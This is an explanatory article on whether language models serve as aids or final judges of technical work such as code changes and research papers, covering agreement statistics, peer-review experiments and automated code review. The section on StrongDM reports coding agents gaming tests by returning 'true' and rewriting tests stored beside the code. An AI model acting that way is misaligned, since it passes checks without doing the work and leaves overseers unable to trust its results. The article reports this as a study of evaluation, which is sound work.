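# Language models as aids or as final judges in the evaluation of technical work

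## What separates a decision aid from a final evaluator

Large language models (LLMs) now assess a lot of technical work, including code changes, proofs, research papers and the answers of other language models. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", and it spread quickly after 2023. Expert reviewers are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text, so they are poor at distinguishing a correct argument from a fluent but wrong one. A language model can apply criteria written in plain English and give reasons for its verdict, and it costs little per case.

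A technical artefact is a piece of work whose correctness a specialist can check, such as a code change, a proof, a design or a research paper. A model judge is a language model asked to score, rank, accept or reject an artefact. The model is a decision aid if its output goes to a person who examines the artefact and then decides. It is a final evaluator if its verdict takes effect without a person examining the artefact. People who run such systems disagree about when a model should be a final evaluator. Some would let its verdict stand, some would leave every decision to an expert, and some would divide the cases between the two. Others would rely on tests and proof checkers instead of judgement where they can.

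### How a model judge works

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the process by its inputs and outputs. The judge receives the item to be evaluated, the criteria, an instruction about the mode of evaluation and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking, a label or a written assessment, and may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. For a code change, the prompt might include the changed lines, the surrounding files, the developer's explanation of the change's purpose and a list of grounds for rejection. The model writes a review that ends in "approve" or "reject", and ordinary software extracts that word and passes it on.

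In pointwise evaluation a model scores each item by itself, in pairwise evaluation it picks the better of two, and in listwise evaluation it ranks a whole set. In principle scores imply preferences and preferences imply a ranking, but Li and colleagues warn that model judges are not always this consistent. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when comparing them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A good result in one mode is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do in another. This is a problem for technical work, where the question is normally pointwise (is this patch correct?) but many of the published tests of judges are pairwise.

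A reference answer makes judging easier because it gives the model something to compare the artefact with. Without one, the judge depends on its own knowledge of the subject, which Li and colleagues name as the weakness of reference-free judging in fields the model knows poorly. New technical work seldom comes with a reference answer, and there is less need to check a new proof when a correct one is already available.

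Judges also differ in what they can look at. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separates judges with a fixed context from judges that gather evidence. A fixed-context judge bases its verdict only on the artefact and the material that comes with it. This is often enough for an essay but may not be for a patch, since whether the patch works can depend on the state of files, databases and running programs that appear nowhere in the text. An agentic judge repeatedly takes an action, such as running the code, opening a file or looking up a source, and adds the result to its record of the case until it stops and gives a verdict. In the survey's comparison of such judges, the gains were uneven, but the benchmarks mostly test preferences and so may undervalue the checking.

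### Roles between the two ends

Whether a language model is an aid or a final evaluator depends on what follows from its assessment. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every review by Copilot, the company's automatic code reviewer, now includes an assessment of whether a pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review) is ready to approve. By default, this assessment does not count toward the conditions for merging the change, and the people on the project decide what to do with it. An administrator can turn on a setting that lets Copilot submit an approval, which counts toward the number the repository requires. As described in the announcement, the setting changes only the effect of the assessment. Copilot can then be the final evaluator in a repository that requires one approval, but a person may still have to review the change if the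 repository requires two.

"Aid" and "final evaluator" describe a judge's role in a decision, not its quality. Which role is sensible depends on both the judge's accuracy and how much harm a mistake would do. A team could therefore let a mediocre judge make the final decision on spelling corrections in documentation, but use an excellent one only for advice on flight-control software.

The idea of a scale between decision aid and final evaluator comes from the study of automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. They distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. They also argued that automation changes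 what people do, rather than merely doing some of their work for them.

The scale for assessing technical work has roughly five steps. On the lowest, the expert works alone. On the second, the model lists possible faults, and the expert follows them up or ignores them. Copilot's default review works this way. According to GitHub's documentation, it leaves comments labelled high, medium or low severity, and the review counts as neither an approval nor a request for changes. On the third step, the model recommends acceptance or rejection, and a person examines the artefact and decides. On the fourth, the model decides, subject to spot checks or appeal. On the highest, the model decides alone.

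Spot checks and appeals catch different mistakes. A developer has good reason to appeal when the model rejects a correct change, but no reason to appeal when it approves a faulty one, and probably does not know about the fault. Only someone who checks a sample of the approved changes will find those errors.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar scale for language models in information retrieval, where assessors decide whether a document is relevant to a query. Its four levels are human judgment, AI assistance, human verification and full automation. Human verification includes a set-up in which two models each judge a document and a person intervenes only when they disagree. By the definitions above, this is a mixture of aid and final evaluator, because the pair has the final say when the models agree and no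 one examines the document. Faggioli and colleagues note that models trained on very similar web text may produce highly correlated judgments, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence of a correct judgment than it seems.

Labels such as "human in the loop" can hide the fact that a model is the final evaluator. Benjamin Stark writes that at Ona, a company that sells coding agents, a bot has approved low-risk code changes since March 2026. These changes need no other review, though a person still clicks the merge button. Median time to first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to under 5 minutes. The click keeps a person formally in charge of the merge, but if nobody has read the change, only the model has evaluated it.

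Most organisations that let a model give final approval also give it less authority over other work. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* (2026) reports that AI approves over 19% of pull requests in the company's two main codebases with no human reviewer. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe a large repository at Vercel, a web-hosting company, where an agent reviews and merges low-risk changes, though developers can still ask for a human review. GitHub lets administrators choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so the same model can be the final evaluator for one folder and an adviser for another. Some systems also escalate doubtful cases to an expert.

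### What a verdict can be checked against

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires something to compare its verdicts with. The three main candidates measure slightly different things.

An executable check is a program, such as a test suite or a proof checker, that returns pass or fail. Because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, it is the most reliable reference available for whatever the check covers. But a patch can pass every test and still be wrong in a way the tests don't cover.

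Expert consensus covers much more, including whether a design is sensible or a paper's conclusions follow from its data. But experts disagree with one another, and a judge that departs from the consensus may be wrong or may have found an error in it. Asking experts which of two answers they prefer also differs from asking which is correct. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on both kinds of benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth against the expert preferences in MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers, and twentieth against the correctness labels in JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and coding. The judges' scores on MT-Bench are close together, so small differences there move a model several places, but a drop this large is still a reason not to assume that a result on preference carries over to correctness.

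The third candidate is later outcomes, such as someone reverting a code change or another laboratory failing to replicate a paper. These come nearest to what people care about. Vercel found no reverts among 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review, and 2 among 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that combines eligibility checks, a risk score, a review by a language model and deterministic validation. Changes that go through RADAR cause production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. That difference is weak evidence about the language model's judgment, because RADAR handles only changes that already looked safe. Vercel's comparison is better because both groups are low-risk, but with so few reverts it can rule out only a large difference. Both reports also come from companies describing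 their own systems.

Outcomes also arrive late, and only when someone notices them. A change with a defect that stays hidden for a year counts as a success until the defect is found. Because a rejected change never runs, outcomes can reveal a judge's mistaken approvals but rarely its mistaken rejections.

### Counting the errors

Suppose experts have reviewed 1,000 of a team's code changes and found 100 defective and 900 sound. Their findings are the reference verdict, which the test treats as correct. A model judge then reviews all 1,000 changes and flags 80 of the defective ones and 90 of the sound ones.

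| | Judge flags | Judge approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the judge and the experts reach the same verdict. Here it is 80 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 89%, which is slightly lower than the 90% a program would score by approving everything without reading it.

The judge makes 20 false acceptances, approving a fifth of the defective changes, and 90 false rejections, rejecting a tenth of the sound ones. Only 80 of the 170 changes it flags (47%) are defective.

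The consequences of these errors depend on the model's role. If it is a final evaluator, 20 defective changes go into the product and 90 sound ones go back to their authors unnecessarily. If it is an aid and an expert reads everything, the 90 wrong flags take up some of the expert's time, but the expert may still catch the 20 missed defects. In a common intermediate arrangement, the expert reads only the flagged changes. The model is then an aid for those 170 changes and a final evaluator for the other 830, even if the team calls it an aid.

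Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for the flattery in the agreement rate. It measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if they kept their overall proportions but assigned labels independently. The judge flags 17% of changes and the experts flag 10%, so by chance they would both flag 0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7% of changes and both pass 0.83 × 0.90 = 74.7%, for a total of 76.4%. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53. The program that approves everything has a kappa of 0.

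*Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.80 between human annotators on 1,994 items with three annotations each. That is a reasonable benchmark where the reference is consensus, since we can hardly expect a judge to agree with people much better than they agree with each other. Norman and colleagues found that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. Some of the gap between these figures probably comes from ties, because their agreement rate leaves out pairs the human rater called a tie. With two equally common labels and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

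Kappa can also mislead when defects are rare. The same judge, which catches 80% of defects and wrongly flags 10% of sound changes, would have a kappa of 0.70 if half of the changes were defective but about 0.12 if only one in a hundred were, even though its error rates are the same in both cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason, citing a paradox that Cicchetti and Feinstein described in 1990, in which agreement is high but kappa is low. In one of its validation sets, the annotators' initial preferences agreed on 49 of 50 items. One of the measures it prefers, PABAK, adjusts for the skew by fixing chance agreement at one half when there are two labels. That suits a check on whether annotators agree, but it would not help with the earlier code changes, where PABAK is 0.78 for the judge and 0.80 for the program that approves everything.

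*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging two rates, the share of bad items that the judge catches and the share of good items that it passes. In the example this gives 85% for the judge and 50% for blanket approval, however rare the defects. In a real case from the paper, 8.3% of 1,000 items violated a safety policy. One judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable items, while another caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge had higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, although it missed 36 violations and the first missed 20. The first had higher balanced accuracy, but a team should not necessarily prefer it, because it also raised 64 more false alarms. Any single score gives each kind of error a fixed weight, and the right weights for a gate on production code may be quite different from those for a list of suggestions.

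### One artefact or an average over many

The verdicts discussed so far each concern one artefact, but many uses of model judges concern an average, such as which of two models writes fewer defective patches or whether this month's code is better than last month's. A judge that is poor at assessing single artefacts can still be serviceable for comparing averages. Faggioli and colleagues cite work by MacAvaney and Soldaini in which automatic relevance judgments correlated poorly with those of human assessors but produced a comparable ranking of search systems. Using automatic judgments can save assessors considerable time. In one evaluation campaign of the kind Faggioli and colleagues discuss, 129 systems and 50 topics produced more than 86,000 documents, which took assessors over 700 hours to judge.

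Collot and colleagues show why this can work. The defect rate that a judge reports equals the share of defects it catches times the true defect rate, plus the share of sound items it wrongly flags times the true share of sound items. For the 1,000 changes, that is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 17%, well above the true 10%. If a second team's code has a true rate of 20%, the judge will report 24%. Both figures are wrong, but their order is right. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 7 because the judge scales it by a constant factor, here 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, known as Youden's J.

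The reasoning depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on both teams' work. If the second team's code comes from a model whose mistakes the judge tends to miss, and the judge catches only 35% of them, that team's reported rate drops to 15% and the worse code is ranked higher. Adding more cases won't fix this, because it reduces only the random part of the error.

Given a sample of expert verdicts, statistical methods can correct the reported 17% toward the true 10%, but they do not identify which 20 of the 830 approved changes are defective.

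## The case for letting the model's verdict stand

The argument for making a model the final evaluator is that technical work now arrives faster than experts can examine it, that experts' verdicts are inconsistent and so set a weaker standard than they seem to, and that current models do at least as well as the experts a team or journal can actually get. On this view, involving a person adds time without improving the result. The model doesn't have to be very accurate, because the alternative may be a hurried review or none at all.

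### More work than experts can read

The most detailed evidence on volume comes from software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI tools. The company met the goal in the tenth month, when it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 and labelling about 90% of them as AI-authored. The median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each handled about twice as many pull requests as before.

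Automated review made up most of the difference. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a person also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. It looks as if each person could read only a fixed amount carefully and approved the extra work without doing so.

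This is a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its productivity gains as an upper bound. Evidence from elsewhere is less precise but points the same way. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said that more pull requests needed review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole gap.

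Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, while the quality of the writing has fallen, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026). Preprints (papers posted online before peer review) usually get no evaluation unless a model provides one. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* describes a system that scored 57,455 biology preprints for originality and validity. Its developer, Oded Rechavi, estimates that even a fairly shallow reading takes eight hours and that each paper needs three readers, or about 1.4 million hours for the whole set. The scores correlated with the rank of the journals that later published the papers, although some low-scoring papers reached high-ranking journals and some high-scoring ones did not. Rechavi's company produced both the scores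 and the white paper that defends them.

Teams and journals that are short of reviewers have to change something, but a team could slow down and a journal could limit submissions instead of relying on AI review. The shortage also makes the popularity of AI review poor evidence of its quality, because teams may adopt it for lack of reviewers, whether or not it is any good. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that rising volume may push developers towards AI review.

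### Two committees, two verdicts

The best-known evidence that experts are inconsistent comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, which the programme chairs ran in 2014. They randomly split the reviewers into two separate committees and sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers in the final comparison, or 25.9%.

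The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the results for 882 papers in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper. They disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Each committee accepted just under 23% of the papers, and if they had picked that many at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Together, the two disagreement rates give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.35.

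One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted, so running the process again would have replaced about half of the programme. The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. One chose 29 for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each was unanimous.

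Some of these papers were close calls. Disagreement fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted two verdicts as consistent if one committee had marked the paper as borderline and the other's verdict was just on the other side of the line between acceptance and rejection.

Most of the disagreement also seems to have been about merit. The organisers accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected only four papers for such a flaw, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Reviewers can disagree indefinitely about whether a correct result is interesting enough for a conference, but they are less likely to keep disagreeing about a wrong step in a proof once someone has pointed it out. The second premise is therefore strong for publication decisions and weaker for questions such as whether a patch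 works.

Inconsistency among experts doesn't show that a model is any better. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), the scores of one system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores agree with each other. This matches the human standard, but the NeurIPS results show how low that standard can be. A model at this level offers verdicts of the same quality at lower cost.

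### Models against the reviewers who are available

Some advocates of AI review argue that a model should be compared with the median reviewer, who is overburdened and working for free. Turner (2026) makes this point in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* and credits it to Paul Bloom, a journal editor. As an example, Turner cites a paper he co-wrote about easing the burden on peer review, which has been under review for more than six months, partly because a reviewer stopped responding.

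King and Worthington (2026) set a harder test in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They took their human reviews from rapidPeer, a service they help run at Harvard, which pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' drafts before journal submission. Reviews are double-blind. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. The study used all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews (ten papers had two). The papers included statistical studies, mathematical models and purely qualitative work.

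Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the anonymised manuscript and rapidPeer's reviewer guidelines, and had no other tools. This is the fairer comparison with a human reviewer. In the tuned condition, which is closer to what a journal would use in practice, it received a specially written prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote this prompt before any judging took place and kept the judging criteria out of it.

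OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper without labels showing which was which. It first listed the topics that mattered for that paper, so that a paper without figures would not be marked on figures. Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing that one review in each pair came from a model.

Times Higher Education reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. The editors preferred it in 26 of 30 judgements (87%). The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, from methods and theory to communication. They contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no fabricated sources. Their advantage remained when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they had the human reviews rewritten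 in the AI's style.

The editors' judgements are better evidence than GPT-5.5's preference for the AI review in every comparison, because language models can prefer text by other language models, even those from different companies. But there are only 30 editor judgements. If all were independent, the 95% confidence interval for how often the editors prefer the AI reviews would run from about 70% to 95%. The real uncertainty is larger because the judgements cover only ten pairs. A preference for the AI reviews still seems likely, at least among these editors.

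The rate of incorrect claims also covers only cases where a reviewer complained about something that was not wrong. It leaves out the flaws a reviewer missed, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws in these papers.

Planting errors in a paper provides a list of errors for reviewers to find. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers read papers on clinical trials that contained planted methodological errors and found 27% of them. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes how a team led by Ruslan Rust gave an extended version of this test to 15 language models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors in the 2008 papers, and even the weakest found more than half. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, because nobody had told them to list every error. Many may have stopped at the first one serious enough to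 justify rejection, and so reached the right verdict after finding only a fraction of the errors.

Other comparisons are more mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated the reviews of three models above the human ones on five of seven criteria. At the AAAI-26 conference, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones at identifying technical errors. A Carnegie Mellon University study found that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. That is a respectable result for the model, and a very good one for journals that can't usually count on the best reviewer.

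### Replies to King and Worthington

Musgrave, a political scientist, accepts that the AI reviews won on nearly every measure but thinks the paper's claims go too far. His main objection is that the judges ranked the reviews without access to the papers. A judge who sees only the reviews can tell which is clearer and more thorough, but not whether its criticisms are true or whether it missed the main problem. King and Worthington separately checked claims against the manuscripts, which answers part of this objection but doesn't show whether the accurate criticisms were the important ones.

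Musgrave also complains that there was no placebo test to separate form from substance. This is less convincing, because the human reviews were rewritten in the AI's style as a test of that kind, and the AI reviews still won. But the rewriting could not change which points a review made, so it does not answer his other objection. The judges scored the reviews against a rubric, which rewards covering everything, while he thinks a good human review finds the few points that matter most and leaves out the small ones. An author revising a draft may well want the longer list, but an editor deciding whether to publish may learn more from one decisive objection than from twenty minor corrections.

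The study contains no verdicts. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard, and Claude worked from the same instructions in the matched condition. Nobody compared Claude's decisions to accept or reject papers with an expert's. King and Worthington also say they did not measure how much later revisions improved the papers, or what would happen to science as a whole if journals switched to AI reviewing. Their results support using models to write reviews, but are only indirect evidence about letting a model decide.

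Turner makes the same distinction. He and two co-authors had earlier proposed that models should check quality while people judge novelty and feasibility. He now thinks this may have been too cautious for the part of reviewing that helps authors improve their work. But he argues that whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal is a judgement about what a field should read, and that an accountable person should make it.

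King and Worthington's own proposal keeps such a person. They suggest that some journals could stop using human reviews routinely. The author would run the paper through the journal's official AI prompt, then submit it with the resulting review and a reply to the criticisms. The editor would read all three, perhaps with a second AI review from a private prompt, and call in human reviewers only where necessary. The private prompt would presumably make it harder for authors to tailor a paper to the public one. The model would replace the reviewers but remain a decision aid, provided that the editor examined the paper itself. An editor who read only the AI review and the author's reply would in effect be letting the model's verdict stand.

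The scheme also has a drawback that would remain even if each AI review were better than the human review it replaced. A human reviewer with narrow tastes affects only a few papers, but if a journal uses one prompt for every submission, the same tastes affect them all. King and Worthington warn that AI reviews may push research towards conventional arguments, and King asked in an interview whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what counts as good science. Musgrave describes critics' related worry that a prompt would lock in whichever views were dominant in a discipline when it was written.

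### Whether adding a person improves the result

The fourth premise is a stronger claim than the third. A model could be better than the available reviewers and still miss things that a reviewer would catch, in which case using both would be best. The fourth premise holds only if the reviewer adds too little to justify the delay.

Some of the figures from He and colleagues fit this. They compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. Across the company, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise as human review declined. If human reviewers had been catching many serious defects, one might expect it to rise.

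But this is weak evidence that the reviewers were unnecessary. Human review declined as AI review spread, and more than two-thirds of pull requests still had a human reviewer at the end. Reversals also miss code that works but is hard to maintain. He et al. conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Brodeur and colleagues that is evidence against letting the model's verdict stand. In the study, 103 teams assessed whether published research could be reproduced. The success rate was 94% for teams without AI, 91% for teams with AI assistance and about 37% for AI-led teams. The teams without AI also found more coding errors. Newer models may well narrow the gap, but letting AI lead made the results much worse on this task. The study gives little support to AI assistance either, since the assisted teams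 did no better than those without AI.

### Software that no person has reviewed

A few software teams already act on all four premises. In February 2026 StrongDM, a company that sells security software, described a team whose rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Another rule forbids people to write code. According to StrongDM, people define what the system should do, the situations it must handle and the constraints on it, and AI agents write the code, test it and revise it until it passes.

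McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, reports how a team replaced review. The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents found shortcuts. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", and it could rewrite a test stored alongside the code. The team therefore switched to what it calls scenarios, which describe a user's task from beginning to end. It often keeps them outside the codebase, away from the agents.

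A language model then judges how the software performs. Many of StrongDM's products contain AI agents themselves, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time, and a simple pass or fail is often too rigid. The team instead measures "satisfaction", the fraction of observed scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user. It built working imitations of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services.

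This is a much more serious replacement for review than asking a model to read the code and approve it, because the verdict is based on what the software does. Its weakness is that people still have to think of the right scenarios. A security hole that no scenario tests won't lower the satisfaction score, but a person reading the code might notice it. The model that judges a run may also miss the same problems as the models that wrote the code.

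McCarthy gives no figures for defects, security incidents or failures in use. Willison (2026), an independent software developer who saw a demonstration before the announcement, can confirm that the team works this way, but a demonstration doesn't show the defect rate. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that the software is security infrastructure, where mistakes can have serious consequences. It argues that the approach upends how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

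*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that a team at OpenAI spent five months building a product in which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line, including the tests. The team estimates that this took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. The product has daily users inside the company and a few outside testers, and Lopopolo says that it "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed". *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a summary of a talk by Lopopolo published by the software vendor ZenML, says that the team does no human code review and relies on automated tests and other programmed safeguards. Output rose from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week with GPT-5.2 to 70 with GPT-5.5.

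These figures measure speed, which nobody disputes. A product that breaks and gets fixed may be acceptable as an internal tool, but the accounts omit how often it breaks and how much damage the failures do. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary published on Martin Fowler's software engineering website, calls the result a real product, with more than a million lines of code. But it argues that a good system of automated safeguards should direct human effort to where it matters most, and need not aim to eliminate it.

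Vercel and Meta have published outcomes, but only for low-risk changes, so their good record tells us little about a policy of reviewing nothing.

Other projects have stopped reviewing some code without doing much to replace the review. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that a person wrote with an AI closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds of these came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing, and they got through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. StrongDM's team, by contrast, deliberately gave up human review and built scenarios to replace it.

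## The case for leaving the decision to experts

The opposite position is that an expert should examine each piece of work and decide, with a model advising at most. Its supporters argue that models miss what matters most, such as whether the work is important or suits its purpose. They also argue that someone must be accountable for each verdict, and that experts who stop judging lose the skill they would need to check the model. They fear, too, that a few models judging everything would narrow what counts as good work.

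These arguments fail in different circumstances. Better models could overcome the complaint about importance and purpose, but would not settle who is responsible for mistakes. Skill loss matters only while someone needs to check the model. Uniformity matters much more for work that can be good in several ways, such as research papers, than for work with one right answer.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest test of a model used only as an aid took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed its papers between August and November 2025. Submissions had doubled in a year to more than 30,000, and the organisers recruited over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled review from a model and at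 least two from people.

The model's review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. Senior committee members and area chairs could read it alongside the human reviews when choosing which papers advanced to a second round. In that round, the papers received more human reviews, and authors could reply to all the reviews, including the model's.

The system was much more elaborate than a single request for a review. Software first converted each PDF into text with structured equations and tables, because the model, GPT-5, misread these in the PDF alone. The model then examined the paper in five stages:

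- story: the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim
- presentation: clarity and organisation
- evaluations: baselines, data, measures and statistics
- correctness: equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables
- significance: how the paper compares with published work

Each stage used the findings from earlier stages. The model could run Python code when checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web when assessing significance. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. A second model looked for problems such as offensive language or text that identified an author, and the organisers inspected the reviews it flagged.

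Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits. In a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, the organisers found no invented references, a common fault of language models. The only mistake they found was a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, 2,009 about reviews written by a model and 3,825 about reviews written by people. They rated statements about each review from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). On average, the model reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table shows their five largest advantages and three disadvantages.

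| Criterion | Model reviews' advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
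| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

The model reviews identified more technical errors in the papers but also contained more errors of their own. Raising more points could easily lead to both.

The respondents chose whether to reply, and authors favoured the model more strongly than committee members did. Some authors may have resented the people who rejected their papers, and the model had not given a verdict. Resentment can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the model reviews as more thorough.

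Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the model's review had found concerns that a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said that it had not. In the written comments, the most frequent complaint specific to the pilot was that the model judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

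This fits the argument that models are better at finding faults than at weighing them. The 49.4% is weaker support than it looks, because any single reviewer overlooks points that another would catch. The 13.8% is also hard to interpret, because the committee members may have already judged the papers correctly or may have ignored good advice. Every paper received a model review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews improved the decisions.

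The pilot also does not show how a model would have decided. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports an experiment in which six OpenAI models made such decisions, reviewing 137 anonymised manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference under the conference's reviewer guidelines. Four models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter.

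Part of this gap comes from calibration, because nobody told the models how many papers the conference could take. An editor could correct for this by ranking the papers by score and accepting only the top quarter. But that works only if the scores separate good papers from weak ones, which is doubtful when a model approves almost all of them. The AAAI-26 reviews also used GPT-5, so the organisers were probably wise not to ask it for verdicts.

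### Planted faults

Survey answers record what people thought of the reviews. Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS, named after the five review stages, to measure how many faults the system finds. A language model made 783 damaging edits, such as removing a baseline from an experiment, to 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The staged system and a single-prompt baseline then each reviewed every altered paper.

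| Type of fault | Number planted | Found by single prompt | Found by staged system | Sampled faults that both human checkers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

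The staged system found 63.9% of the faults, compared with 42.9% for the single prompt. A model judged whether each review had caught its fault. Two people checked 40 of the model's verdicts and agreed that 39 were correct, so the scoring seems sound.

It is more doubtful whether the faults were all worth reporting. Two people inspected a sample of 35 and agreed that only 22 were errors a reviewer ought to mention. The system did worst on significance, as its critics would expect, but the checkers accepted fewer than half of the sampled significance faults, so some of the apparent misses may be edits that a sensible reviewer would ignore. The model also left some faults it had caught out of its final review. Its significance stage caught 53.2% of them, but the final review mentioned only 44.8%.

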